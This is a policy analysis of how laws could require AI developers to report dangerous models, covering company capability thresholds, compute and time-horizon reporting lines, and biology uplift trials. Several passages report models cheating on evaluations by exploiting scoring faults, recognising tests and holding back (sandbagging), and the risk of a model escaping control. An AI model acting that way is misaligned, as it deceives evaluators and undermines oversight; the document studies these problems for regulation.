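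Anthropic originally relied on tests chosen in advance to decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, the company replaced them in October 2024 with a requirement to argue that a model is still far enough below each threshold. The changelog gives two reasons: fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and Anthropic's best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. In the current version, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot give detailed advance notice of which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. This is probably an honest account of the state of the science. But it means that the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by weighing evidence, so a law that copied the approach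 would depend on the company's judgement.

Anthropic also loosened its retesting schedule in 2024. The old policy required tests every three months, which pushed staff to test often at the expense of thoroughness. The new one allowed six months of accumulated improvements, or a fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), before the next round of tests. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also promises to publish an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has already analysed in public. That promise is the closest thing in the policy to a capability report, but it is voluntary and does not cover the risk that an internal model could help with weapons.

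### What the companies' thresholds cover

The table lists the levels that three leading developers use. The Google DeepMind row follows version 3.0 of its framework, which METR's December 2025 comparison covers.

| Developer | Levels | Domains | What a developer does when a model reaches a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
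| Anthropic | Four separate thresholds | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Applies its own planned protections; recommends stronger ones to the whole industry |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Applies security and deployment measures |

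OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capability, which makes existing routes to severe harm significantly worse, from Critical capability, which opens an unprecedented route. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a Critical model, given suitable tools and access, could discover new weaknesses in many strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing it at every stage. The framework may change soon, since OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

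The biology thresholds are similar, but a model could reach one without reaching another. OpenAI's High level covers meaningful help to novices making known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's lower threshold requires significant help to people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree, and only for weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that helped a novice make a known but fairly limited poison might therefore reach OpenAI's level but not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's equivalent covers extra expected harm "at severe scale" from people with low to medium resources. All three companies define the level by comparison with what people could do otherwise, so their biology thresholds already include a measure of uplift.

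Anthropic's higher biology threshold is far more demanding. A model crosses it only if a well-funded team that would otherwise need one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists could use the model instead to design and deploy a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

Companies' thresholds differ even more in cybersecurity. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, although METR listed cyber operations among the threats that an earlier version covered. If a law only required companies to report models that crossed the companies' own thresholds, OpenAI would have to report a model that could attack power stations, but Anthropic would not.

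Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most precisely worded of its four. A model can meet it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The alternative route is a "dramatic acceleration" in the company's overall progress, with four conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
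- That rate is also double the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to speed progress up further.

Anthropic explains "double" with an example in which compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so the yearly gain becomes 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

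### Who should set the level

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their own thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice requires more. Under Measure 4.1, signatories' risk tiers must be based on capabilities, be measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. This last condition is useful for reporting because there is always a threshold the model has yet to cross. But under both SB 53 and the Code, the company decides where to set the thresholds.

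Companies know their models best and can revise a threshold in weeks. Anthropic revised its own in April, May and July 2026, and few regulators could act that quickly. But company thresholds are hard to compare, and a law that relied on them would be toughest on whichever developer had written the strictest policy. A regulator could set one threshold for all developers and prevent them from changing it, but it would depend on them for much of its technical knowledge, and its rules could be out of date by the time they took effect.

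OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on capability, and want companies to show that their safeguards are adequate before a model exceeds one, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' values, but outsiders cannot verify them, and a shared measure is useful to a regulator only if someone other than the developer can reproduce it. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

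### Setting a reporting line below the danger level

If the law requires a report only when a model becomes dangerous, the government has no time to prepare. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore argues that the reporting threshold should be lower than the threshold at which development must pause, with a "significant buffer" between them. She is writing about a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence, run as a single effort, so the reports go from technical teams to the project's leaders rather than from companies to a regulator. She recommends reports every quarter, each time effective compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a list drawn up in advance.

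Her reasons for early reporting apply to private companies too. A thief could steal a model, or the model could escape control, before anyone releases it. Its abilities can also surprise its developers and improve in jumps. If anything, a private company's report needs to come even earlier, because the leaders of a government project could order a pause themselves, while a regulator may have to persuade the company, brief other agencies and warn the owners of vulnerable systems. Anthropic's policy also says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research.

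Calculating how far below the danger level to set the reporting threshold requires a unit of ability. One such unit is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has established that danger begins at any particular number of hours.

Suppose danger begins when a model can do 20-hour tasks, the length of task models can do doubles every four months, and the government wants six months' warning. Six months is one and a half doublings, so the reporting threshold should be 20 ÷ 2^1.5, or about 7 hours.

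That assumes the developer tests continuously. If it tests every three months, a model could cross the line the day after a test and nobody would know until the next one. The line must therefore allow for nine months, or 2.25 doublings, which puts it at 20 ÷ 2^2.25, or about 4 hours. In general:

reporting line = danger level ÷ 2^((warning time + gap between tests) ÷ doubling time)

A faster doubling time lowers the line again. METR estimated 89 days in January 2026, though some later estimates are nearer four months.

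| Gap between tests | Line if ability doubles every 4 months | Line if ability doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| None (continuous testing) | about 7 hours | about 4.8 hours |
| 3 months | about 4 hours | about 2.4 hours |
| 6 months | 2.5 hours | about 1.2 hours |

The gap between tests matters far more than the reporting deadline, though the bills focus more on the deadline. The 7-day limit in H.R. 9477 would lower a 7-hour threshold by only about 4%, while moving from three-monthly to six-monthly tests would lower a 4-hour threshold by about 40%. Legislators who want earlier warning should focus more on how often companies must test than on whether they have three or seven days to report.

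The formula can trigger a report too late if its inputs are wrong. If danger begins at 10 hours instead of 20, the report arrives one doubling time late, which at four months uses up four of the six months' warning. The formula also assumes steady growth, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale among the limits of its misalignment assessment. No one has an equivalent of the time horizon for help with biological weapons, where the obstacle may be a single piece of practical knowledge rather than the length of a task.

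Anthropic's 2023 policy used a sixfold margin in effective compute, but the company dropped the figure the following year, writing that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about the right margin. That is a fair criticism of any exact figure, but it doesn't justify having no margin. Uncertainty about the danger level is a reason to set the reporting threshold lower, even though this means more reports about harmless models.

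A law could instead require a report when the developer *expects* a model to cross the danger level within six months. The EU's notice of high-impact capabilities already works partly this way. The developer can base its forecast on everything it knows, including results from unfinished training runs. But a regulator would find a forecast harder to check than a test result, which it can verify by rerunning the test.

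### One model on both sides of a line

METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) lists a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Cheating here means getting credit without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

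With an illustrative danger level of 20 hours, the same model is well below the level at 11.3 hours and far above it at 71. If ability doubles every four months, the low figure would mean that models were still about three months from the danger level. The middle figure, 71 hours, would mean that they had passed it about seven months earlier, and the highest would mean that they had passed it more than a year earlier.

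The right way to score cheating for a reporting rule is not obvious. A model that cheats on a programming task has not shown that it can write the program, but it may have shown that it can find and exploit a flaw in a system, which is close to what a cyber threshold is meant to detect. A threshold rule therefore has to specify, before the test, how to score cheating, or the developer will choose a method after seeing the results.

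A reporting line reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. All three figures are above every line in the table, so OpenAI would have had to file a report whichever method it used. The dispute would then have been about how urgently the government should respond.

The example also shows a drawback of low thresholds. Once leading models have passed the threshold, every new model from a leading company will probably pass it too, and officials will learn very little from a report that arrives with every release. One solution would be to require a new report at each further doubling.

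### Where thresholds fail

Weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe. Suppose it halves the time horizon a developer measures. A model that has reached the 7-hour line then scores 3.5 hours, and the report comes one doubling late. At four months per doubling, this leaves two months of the intended six, even though the company followed the rule.

Legislators could try to specify how much effort developers must put into elicitation. Anthropic's 2023 policy set aside 1% of compute for it, which an auditor could have checked. The 2024 version replaced this with a requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries. That better describes what matters, but it's harder to verify because nobody knows exactly how hard a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service will try. More effort by testers may also not be enough, because a model that knows it is being tested could hold back.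 Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. OpenAI is studying deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, but has set no threshold for it.

Tests also saturate, meaning that models score too highly for the test to distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have reached this point, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still judged in August that it had not met the threshold, but it was "less confident" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. A developer in this position has to rely on staff surveys, productivity estimates and trends across models, which are all easier to dispute than a test score.

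A related problem with Anthropic's higher biology threshold is that it has no published score. In one exercise, teams of experts worked on biological problems with Claude Mythos 5.2, and no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not reached the threshold but pointed out that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have been high enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity. The level refers to "automating" attacks, so a model that made human attackers far more effective might not reach it.

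Thresholds also miss abilities that nobody has named. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five areas the company is studying, including autonomous replication and nuclear and radiological risks, but sets no High or Critical level for them. The same update moved persuasion out of the framework. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the earlier version had a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. A model with that ability would now cross no OpenAI threshold, though Google DeepMind still tracks harmful manipulation. The Secretary's power to extend the list in H.R. 9477 would help only after someone had thought of an ability to add.

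### A threshold that moved

Companies can also rewrite the thresholds that bind them, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the best-documented example. The company changed the definition in April 2026 and again on 8 July. In July, it decided that a model would not cross the threshold if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors kept overall progress steady or slowing. Its reason was that the threshold was meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. It added that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

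This is a reasonable argument, and the company published it. But the company also narrowed the threshold when its models were close to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

The public version of Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it called exceeding two "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Even so, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards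 thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

In a separate study, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A threshold of two falls inside that range. Ajeya Cotra of METR interpreted the same evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A reporting threshold of 1.5 would have avoided most of this argument, because even the bottom of METR's range reaches it.

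On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. As Zinner argues, the two statements are compatible, since the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's direction. But a reporting rule that covered only individual models would have missed what the company disclosed to investors. Anthropic did not name the future models or give the forecasts behind the decision.

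### The case for thresholds anyway

Thresholds are still useful. A developer can know before testing which results will require a report, so it can prepare its staff and lawyers. Outsiders can check the developer's conclusion against the evidence. And a company that has agreed to report any model that breaks into three out of ten test networks cannot easily justify failing to report one that breaks into four.

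The Anthropic episode supports this as much as it undermines it. METR could calculate 1.97 and compare it with two only because Anthropic had written down a number, and it could not have done the same with a promise to report "serious" acceleration. In February, when Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated research was very low, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support the conclusion. Public definitions give critics something specific to disagree with, and Anthropic's changelog shows when a definition has changed.

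Audits need access to evidence, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. A law could give officials the unredacted version and keep it confidential, which a voluntary review for the public cannot do.

The argument from predictability is strongest for thresholds with fixed tests and scores, but companies have mostly avoided writing these, and they go out of date fastest. As a workable compromise, a regulator could define the domains and levels in words and require each developer to file its tests, scores and scoring rules before it evaluates a model. The developer could still update them, but it would have to tell the regulator first and could not apply a change to a model it had already tested. This would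 deal with rewritten thresholds and most disputes about scoring, but not with abilities that nobody had named.

### What compute can and cannot stand in for

Many laws, including SB 53 and the EU AI Act, count the computing operations used to train a model, which avoids the difficulty of measuring its abilities. Developers can estimate the total before training begins, and auditors can check it against records of chips and running time. The count does not depend on testers eliciting the model's abilities, and the model cannot lower it by underperforming on tests.

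This makes compute a good way to decide who has to test and when. A law could require an evaluation before any training run above a certain size, during the run, and each time effective compute grows by a set amount. Hastings-Woodhouse noted that OpenAI's framework had called for retests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

Compute can't show what a model can do, though. The count is the same whether the training data taught the model to write poetry or to attack power stations. It also leaves out improvements in algorithms, better tools and much of the work that developers do on a model after its main training. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year combines threefold growth in compute with threefold growth in algorithms, for ninefold progress overall. If the pace doubled to 81-fold while compute still grew threefold,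 algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, and the growth in compute wouldn't reveal the change.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and attributed most of it to AI's contribution to research. A reporting rule based on compute alone would not have detected the acceleration. Effective compute would be a better measure because it includes algorithms, but calculating it requires detailed knowledge of a company's methods, so it loses most of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

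OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal obligations, relies on the compute thresholds in the law, but the company judges how dangerous a model is using its *Preparedness Framework*, which does not rely on them.

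## Reporting when a model gives uplift over existing resources

The leading developers' biology thresholds already include a measure of uplift. A law could make uplift the reporting trigger, but somebody would have to compare what people achieve with the model to what similar people achieve without it.

### How researchers measure uplift

The usual method comes from medicine. Researchers recruit volunteers, give some of them the model, give the rest everything except the model, and compare how they do. Their choices in setting up the trial can change the answer:

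- Participants: a model may help a first-year student a great deal and a professor of virology hardly at all, or the other way round.
- Control group: if researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups should be alike on average, and the model is the likeliest cause of any large difference.
- Baseline: the control group might have the internet and textbooks, or the internet, textbooks and last year's AI models.
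- Endpoint: researchers might count correct answers to written questions, sound plans on paper, or working samples from a laboratory.
- Analysis: researchers have to decide how to express the difference and how sure they need to be that it is real.

Uplift can be measured as a ratio or a difference, and the two can rank models differently. If 5% of people succeed without one model and 10% with it, the model doubles the success rate but adds only five percentage points. If 50% succeed without another model and 60% with it, that model adds ten points but raises the rate by only a fifth. With 1,000 people trying in each case, the first model produces 50 extra successes and the second produces 100. A law that refers to "uplift" without specifying the measure would leave developers to choose.

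An uplift trigger is attractive because it excludes abilities that make no practical difference, such as reciting a virology textbook. A threshold based on test scores could require the developer to report a model for this kind of ability, which would give officials nothing to act on. Measuring uplift also captures help that tests tend to miss, such as working out with a beginner why an experiment failed.

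### A trial in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest randomised trial of whether AI models help beginners do hands-on biology. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the software that blocks dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network, including AI summaries in search results.

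Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through three rounds of growth, assembling two pieces of DNA from fragments, and producing a harmless virus in cells. The other two were pipetting accurately and measuring RNA. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Graders did not know which group had produced the samples.

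The main endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about three times in four.

The rest of the results look better for the models. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The team also broke the tasks after pipetting into 22 smaller steps, and more people in the AI group completed the step in 21 cases. The models were least useful in assembling DNA, because they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

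After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of any improvement. This analysis uses far more of the data than the main endpoint, which the team had fixed in advance, but it deserves less weight because they chose it after the trial.

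The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, which a real attacker would have to arrange, and they never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. But the trial may also have understated how much AI can help. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, though a photograph of struggling cells might have been worth asking about. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, although the paper states that funders had no authority over the design. A null result suits the Forum's members, but it is hard to see how they could have influenced the result, given the registered plan and blind grading.

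### What different rules would do with this result

Whether this trial would trigger a report depends on how the law defines uplift. The paper does not give the probabilities of a doubling or the sample sizes below, but they can be calculated from its published figures.

The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but almost nobody finished. If the models had truly doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant effect only about 28% of the time. (Hong and colleagues give 36% for a doubling of the odds.) With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result, more than two and a half times the control group's rate. The trial would have needed 500 to 570 people to have an 80% chance of detecting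 a true doubling.

The pooled estimate allows a rule based on probabilities instead. If its uncertainty is lognormal, a common assumption for ratios, the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 implies a centre of about 1.39 and a standard deviation of about 0.32 on the logarithmic scale. This gives a probability of about 85% for some uplift, which agrees with the paper, and about 13% for at least a doubling.

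| Report if... | Result in the Hong trial | Report? |
|---|---|---|
| The main endpoint shows significant uplift | P = 0.759 | No |
| Any single task shows significant uplift, counting everyone | Cell culture comes closest, P = 0.059 | No |
| The same, counting only people who attended at least 35 sessions | Cell culture, P = 0.025 | Yes |
| The best estimate is at least a doubling | 1.42 times | No |
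| Some uplift is more likely than not | About 85% | Yes |
| The chance of a doubling is at least 10% | About 13% | Yes |

The same data could justify a report or no report. For cell culture, the outcome depends on whether the analysis includes people who dropped out. If a statute required reports of "significant uplift" and left the rest to developers, they would also be deciding whether to report.

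The rules also give developers different incentives about trial size. If the law requires a report only after a statistically significant result, a developer can make a report less likely by running a small trial, because small trials rarely reach significance. If the law requires a report whenever a developer cannot rule out a doubling, a small trial makes a report more likely, so the developer has a reason to recruit more people. The second rule seems better suited to early warning, though it would produce reports about models that turn out to be harmless. How many of these a government should accept depends on how much harm unnecessary reports do compared with missed dangers.

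It is also unclear why the threshold should be a doubling. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what a future repeat of the trial would mean for public safety. They associated a fivefold uplift with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. By that estimate, risk rises much less than laboratory uplift does, presumably because most of the people a model helps have no wish to cause an outbreak and the few who do face other obstacles. These are forecasts, not measurements, but they suggest that an uplift of 1.4 times would raise the danger only slightly.

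### Other endpoints and newer models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects with models of the same generation. The study gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison, though that comparison is a little unfair because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The main finding would satisfy every rule in the table if the law accepted computer-based tasks as an endpoint.

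The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Uplift can therefore grow after a trial ends, as users learn what to ask.

Newer models have also gone through uplift trials, though in written exercises. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise had 16 hours over three days to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos group's protocols were significantly better than those of six people with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the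 Mythos group's average was well short of the level Anthropic had chosen as notable, fewer than 1.8 failures.

Anthropic's trial found a significant difference with only 18 participants, while the Hong trial did not find one with 153. Improved models may explain part of this, but the endpoint also matters. Every participant in Anthropic's trial produced a score and so contributed information, whereas only nine of the 153 in the Hong trial reached the main endpoint. A rule that accepts partial progress as evidence will detect uplift much sooner, but it will also count progress that may never lead to a finished weapon.

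Small trials also produce odd results. An earlier group of ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. The earlier group had four days, while later groups had three, and Anthropic warns that trial conditions may explain some of the differences. A law that relied on comparisons between trials would need to require the same conditions in each.

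### Uplift over what?

All these studies compared people who had AI models with people who had none. A reporting law would not have to use that comparison, and the two House bills that touch on the question differ in which comparisons they would allow.

The weapons clause of H.R. 9477 covers uplift to actors who "would not otherwise possess such capabilities" but does not define "otherwise". It might mean without this particular model, in which case a competitor's model counts as an existing resource, or it might mean without any AI. Under the first meaning, a developer whose model could guide a novice through making a pathogen might have nothing to report if a competitor had released a similar model the month before.

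The FRONTIER Act is clearer, though it uses the comparison only to define catastrophic risk. That definition excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so the baseline includes textbooks and websites but not a rival's chatbot. However, the definition covers a model's help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and this phrase has no exception for AI models. A developer could argue that advice from a free chatbot is publicly available. The exclusion is more specific and supports the opposite reading, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding "from a source other than a foundation model" after "not publicly available".

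Researchers and companies disagree in the same way:

- *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines baseline risk as the risk without the use of large language models at all.
- *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) compares the risk if a developer deploys its AI assistant with the risk if it does not.
- Microsoft considers the uplift a model gives over currently available tools, including open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this because it makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

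OpenAI avoids a moving comparison by using the tools of 2021.

### How a moving baseline hides growing risk

If the baseline includes rival models, it rises with every release. For illustration, suppose the law requires a report when a model raises the success rate on a dangerous task to at least 1.5 times the rate with the best existing resources. Suppose also that 1% of novices can do the task without AI, and that each new leading model multiplies the success rate by 1.4, which is close to the Hong estimate.

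| Model | Novices who succeed | Uplift over the previous best model | Uplift over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | | |
| First | 1.4% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Second | 2.0% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Third | 2.7% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Fourth | 3.8% | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Fifth | 5.4% | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Sixth | 7.5% | 1.4 | 7.5 |

No developer ever has to report, even though the sixth model lets more than seven times as many novices succeed as before. If a new leader appeared every four months, reaching the sixth model would take two years. With a fixed baseline of no AI, the second model would trigger a report. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that a baseline of existing models could let risk grow exponentially.

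A moving baseline also favours the least careful companies. Once one company has released a dangerous model, its competitors can release equally dangerous ones without any duty to report, because their models provide no uplift over what is already available.

There is still a good argument for counting some rival models as existing resources. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a second model with the same ability hardly changes what criminals can do, and officials who already know about the first gain little from a report on the second. The argument is weaker for models available only through a company's website, because the company can add safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. Counting such a model as a permanent resource assumes that its safeguards fail and that the company will never withdraw it. The case for a moving baseline therefore covers open-weight models at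 most.

A fixed baseline has practical problems of its own. People who don't use AI are becoming hard to find. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools at two levels, and four of the 76 people in the control group still reported using them occasionally for study help. Future researchers could reuse the 2025 control group's 6.6% figure instead of recruiting a new group, but a different laboratory with different volunteers might get a different figure for reasons unrelated to AI. As with a low capability threshold, every new leading model would eventually qualify for a report, so the law would again need to require new reports only at each further doubling.

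A rule could avoid most of these problems by using the two baselines for different purposes. Uplift over the no-AI baseline would trigger a report. The report would compare the model with the best open-weight models, to help officials decide how urgently to respond. A developer whose model only matched a freely available one would still have to report, but could file a short notice.

### How long a trial takes

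Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first laboratory session and six months after the last. A government that wants six months' warning would lose all of it waiting for a trial on this timetable. In METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers wrote that setting it up took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The trial used Claude Opus 4 and, in its last days, Opus 4.1, but Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by the month of publication.

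The organiser suggests running large trials about twice a year, rather than for every model, and using them to check the faster tests that developers can run before each release. This would help, but a model that arrived just after one trial closed to new models could wait six months for the next to begin, and the laboratory work would take another two months. According to the post, that delay is acceptable only where a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, and not for models that nobody can recall, which would include open-weight ones.

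H.R. 9477 does not require a trial, and weaker evidence could be enough for a reasonable belief that a model gives uplift. But a company that did not want to report could say that no laboratory trial had shown uplift, and for most models that would be true. A law that uses uplift as a trigger should therefore list which faster kinds of evidence are enough.

| Method | Who takes part | Time | Result | Main weakness |
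|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | 153 novices | 8 weeks in the laboratory, over a year to organise | 1.42 times on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) | Slow, and too small to detect a doubling reliably |
| Computer-based trial (Zhang and colleagues) | 57 novices | Up to 13 hours a task | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) | No hands-on work |
| Protocol-writing trial (Anthropic) | 28 PhD-level biologists in three groups | 16 hours over 3 days | 4.3 critical failures with the newest model, 6.6 with an older one | Small groups, paper only |
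| Expert ratings (Anthropic) | Over a dozen specialists | One structured exercise each | Median of 2 out of 4 | Opinion, no control group |

The last method is probably the fastest that still compares the model with a baseline. Specialists try to get the model's help with a catastrophic weapon, then rate it from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means it offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, so the baseline is what people can find without AI. A score of 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time, and 4 means it gave insights that few people in the world could offer. Anthropic treats a median score of 2 as a meaningful signal that a model can help with known weapons. For its higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, the signal is a score of 4 from at least a third of the experts and no fewer than three.

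Mythos Preview received a median score of 2. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. A law that used the same levels would have required a report about known weapons but not about new ones. Anthropic published the levels with the results, so outsiders can check whether the conclusion follows from the scores, but they cannot check the scores themselves.

One weakness of expert ratings is that people find a model most impressive in the subjects they know least about. Several of Anthropic's experts noticed that the model helped most where the user knew least, and one said this might be partly because errors are harder to spot outside one's own field. Another weakness is that the developer chooses the experts. Both problems would be smaller if an outside body chose the panel and included questions with known answers.

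Ratings may nonetheless be the best evidence available for skilled attackers. According to the METR post, trials with teams of experts would probably be substantially harder than the Hong trial, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's biology assessment for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, urged the company to expand its human-run evaluations, develop new tests for the higher threshold with third parties, and commission independent risk assessments.

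A regulator needs to know how a fast method's results relate to laboratory performance before using it as a trigger. So far there is roughly one comparison. With models from mid-2025, novices were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks and perhaps 1.4 times as successful in the laboratory. The participants and tasks differed, so this comparison is loose, and it doesn't show whether an eightfold gain on computer-based tasks would mean a doubling in the laboratory or no change. Repeating the Hong trial with current models and more participants, and giving the same people the computer-based tasks, would be a good way to find out.

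## Reporting on suspicion and partial evidence

A laboratory trial of uplift takes months, and a developer may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. Until then it has partial evidence, such as a surprising test score, a biologist's concern, or alarming behavior that testers saw once and could not reproduce. Whether the developer must report at that stage depends on how sure the law requires it to be and what event starts the reporting deadline.

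### How sure a developer must be

Laws, bills and company policies use at least five standards of belief, listed here roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Standard | Where it appears | What it asks of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | EU Code of Practice, on whether a model caused an incident | A specific reason to think so |
| "Cannot rule out" | Companies' own decisions about safeguards | An assessment that fails to show the model is below the danger level |
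| "Facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" | Illinois and New York laws, FRONTIER Act | Evidence that would convince a sensible person |
| "Knows, or reasonably believes" | H.R. 9477 | A belief the developer actually holds, on good grounds |
| Demonstrated fact | H.R. 9477's clause on automated AI research | The model has been seen to do the task |

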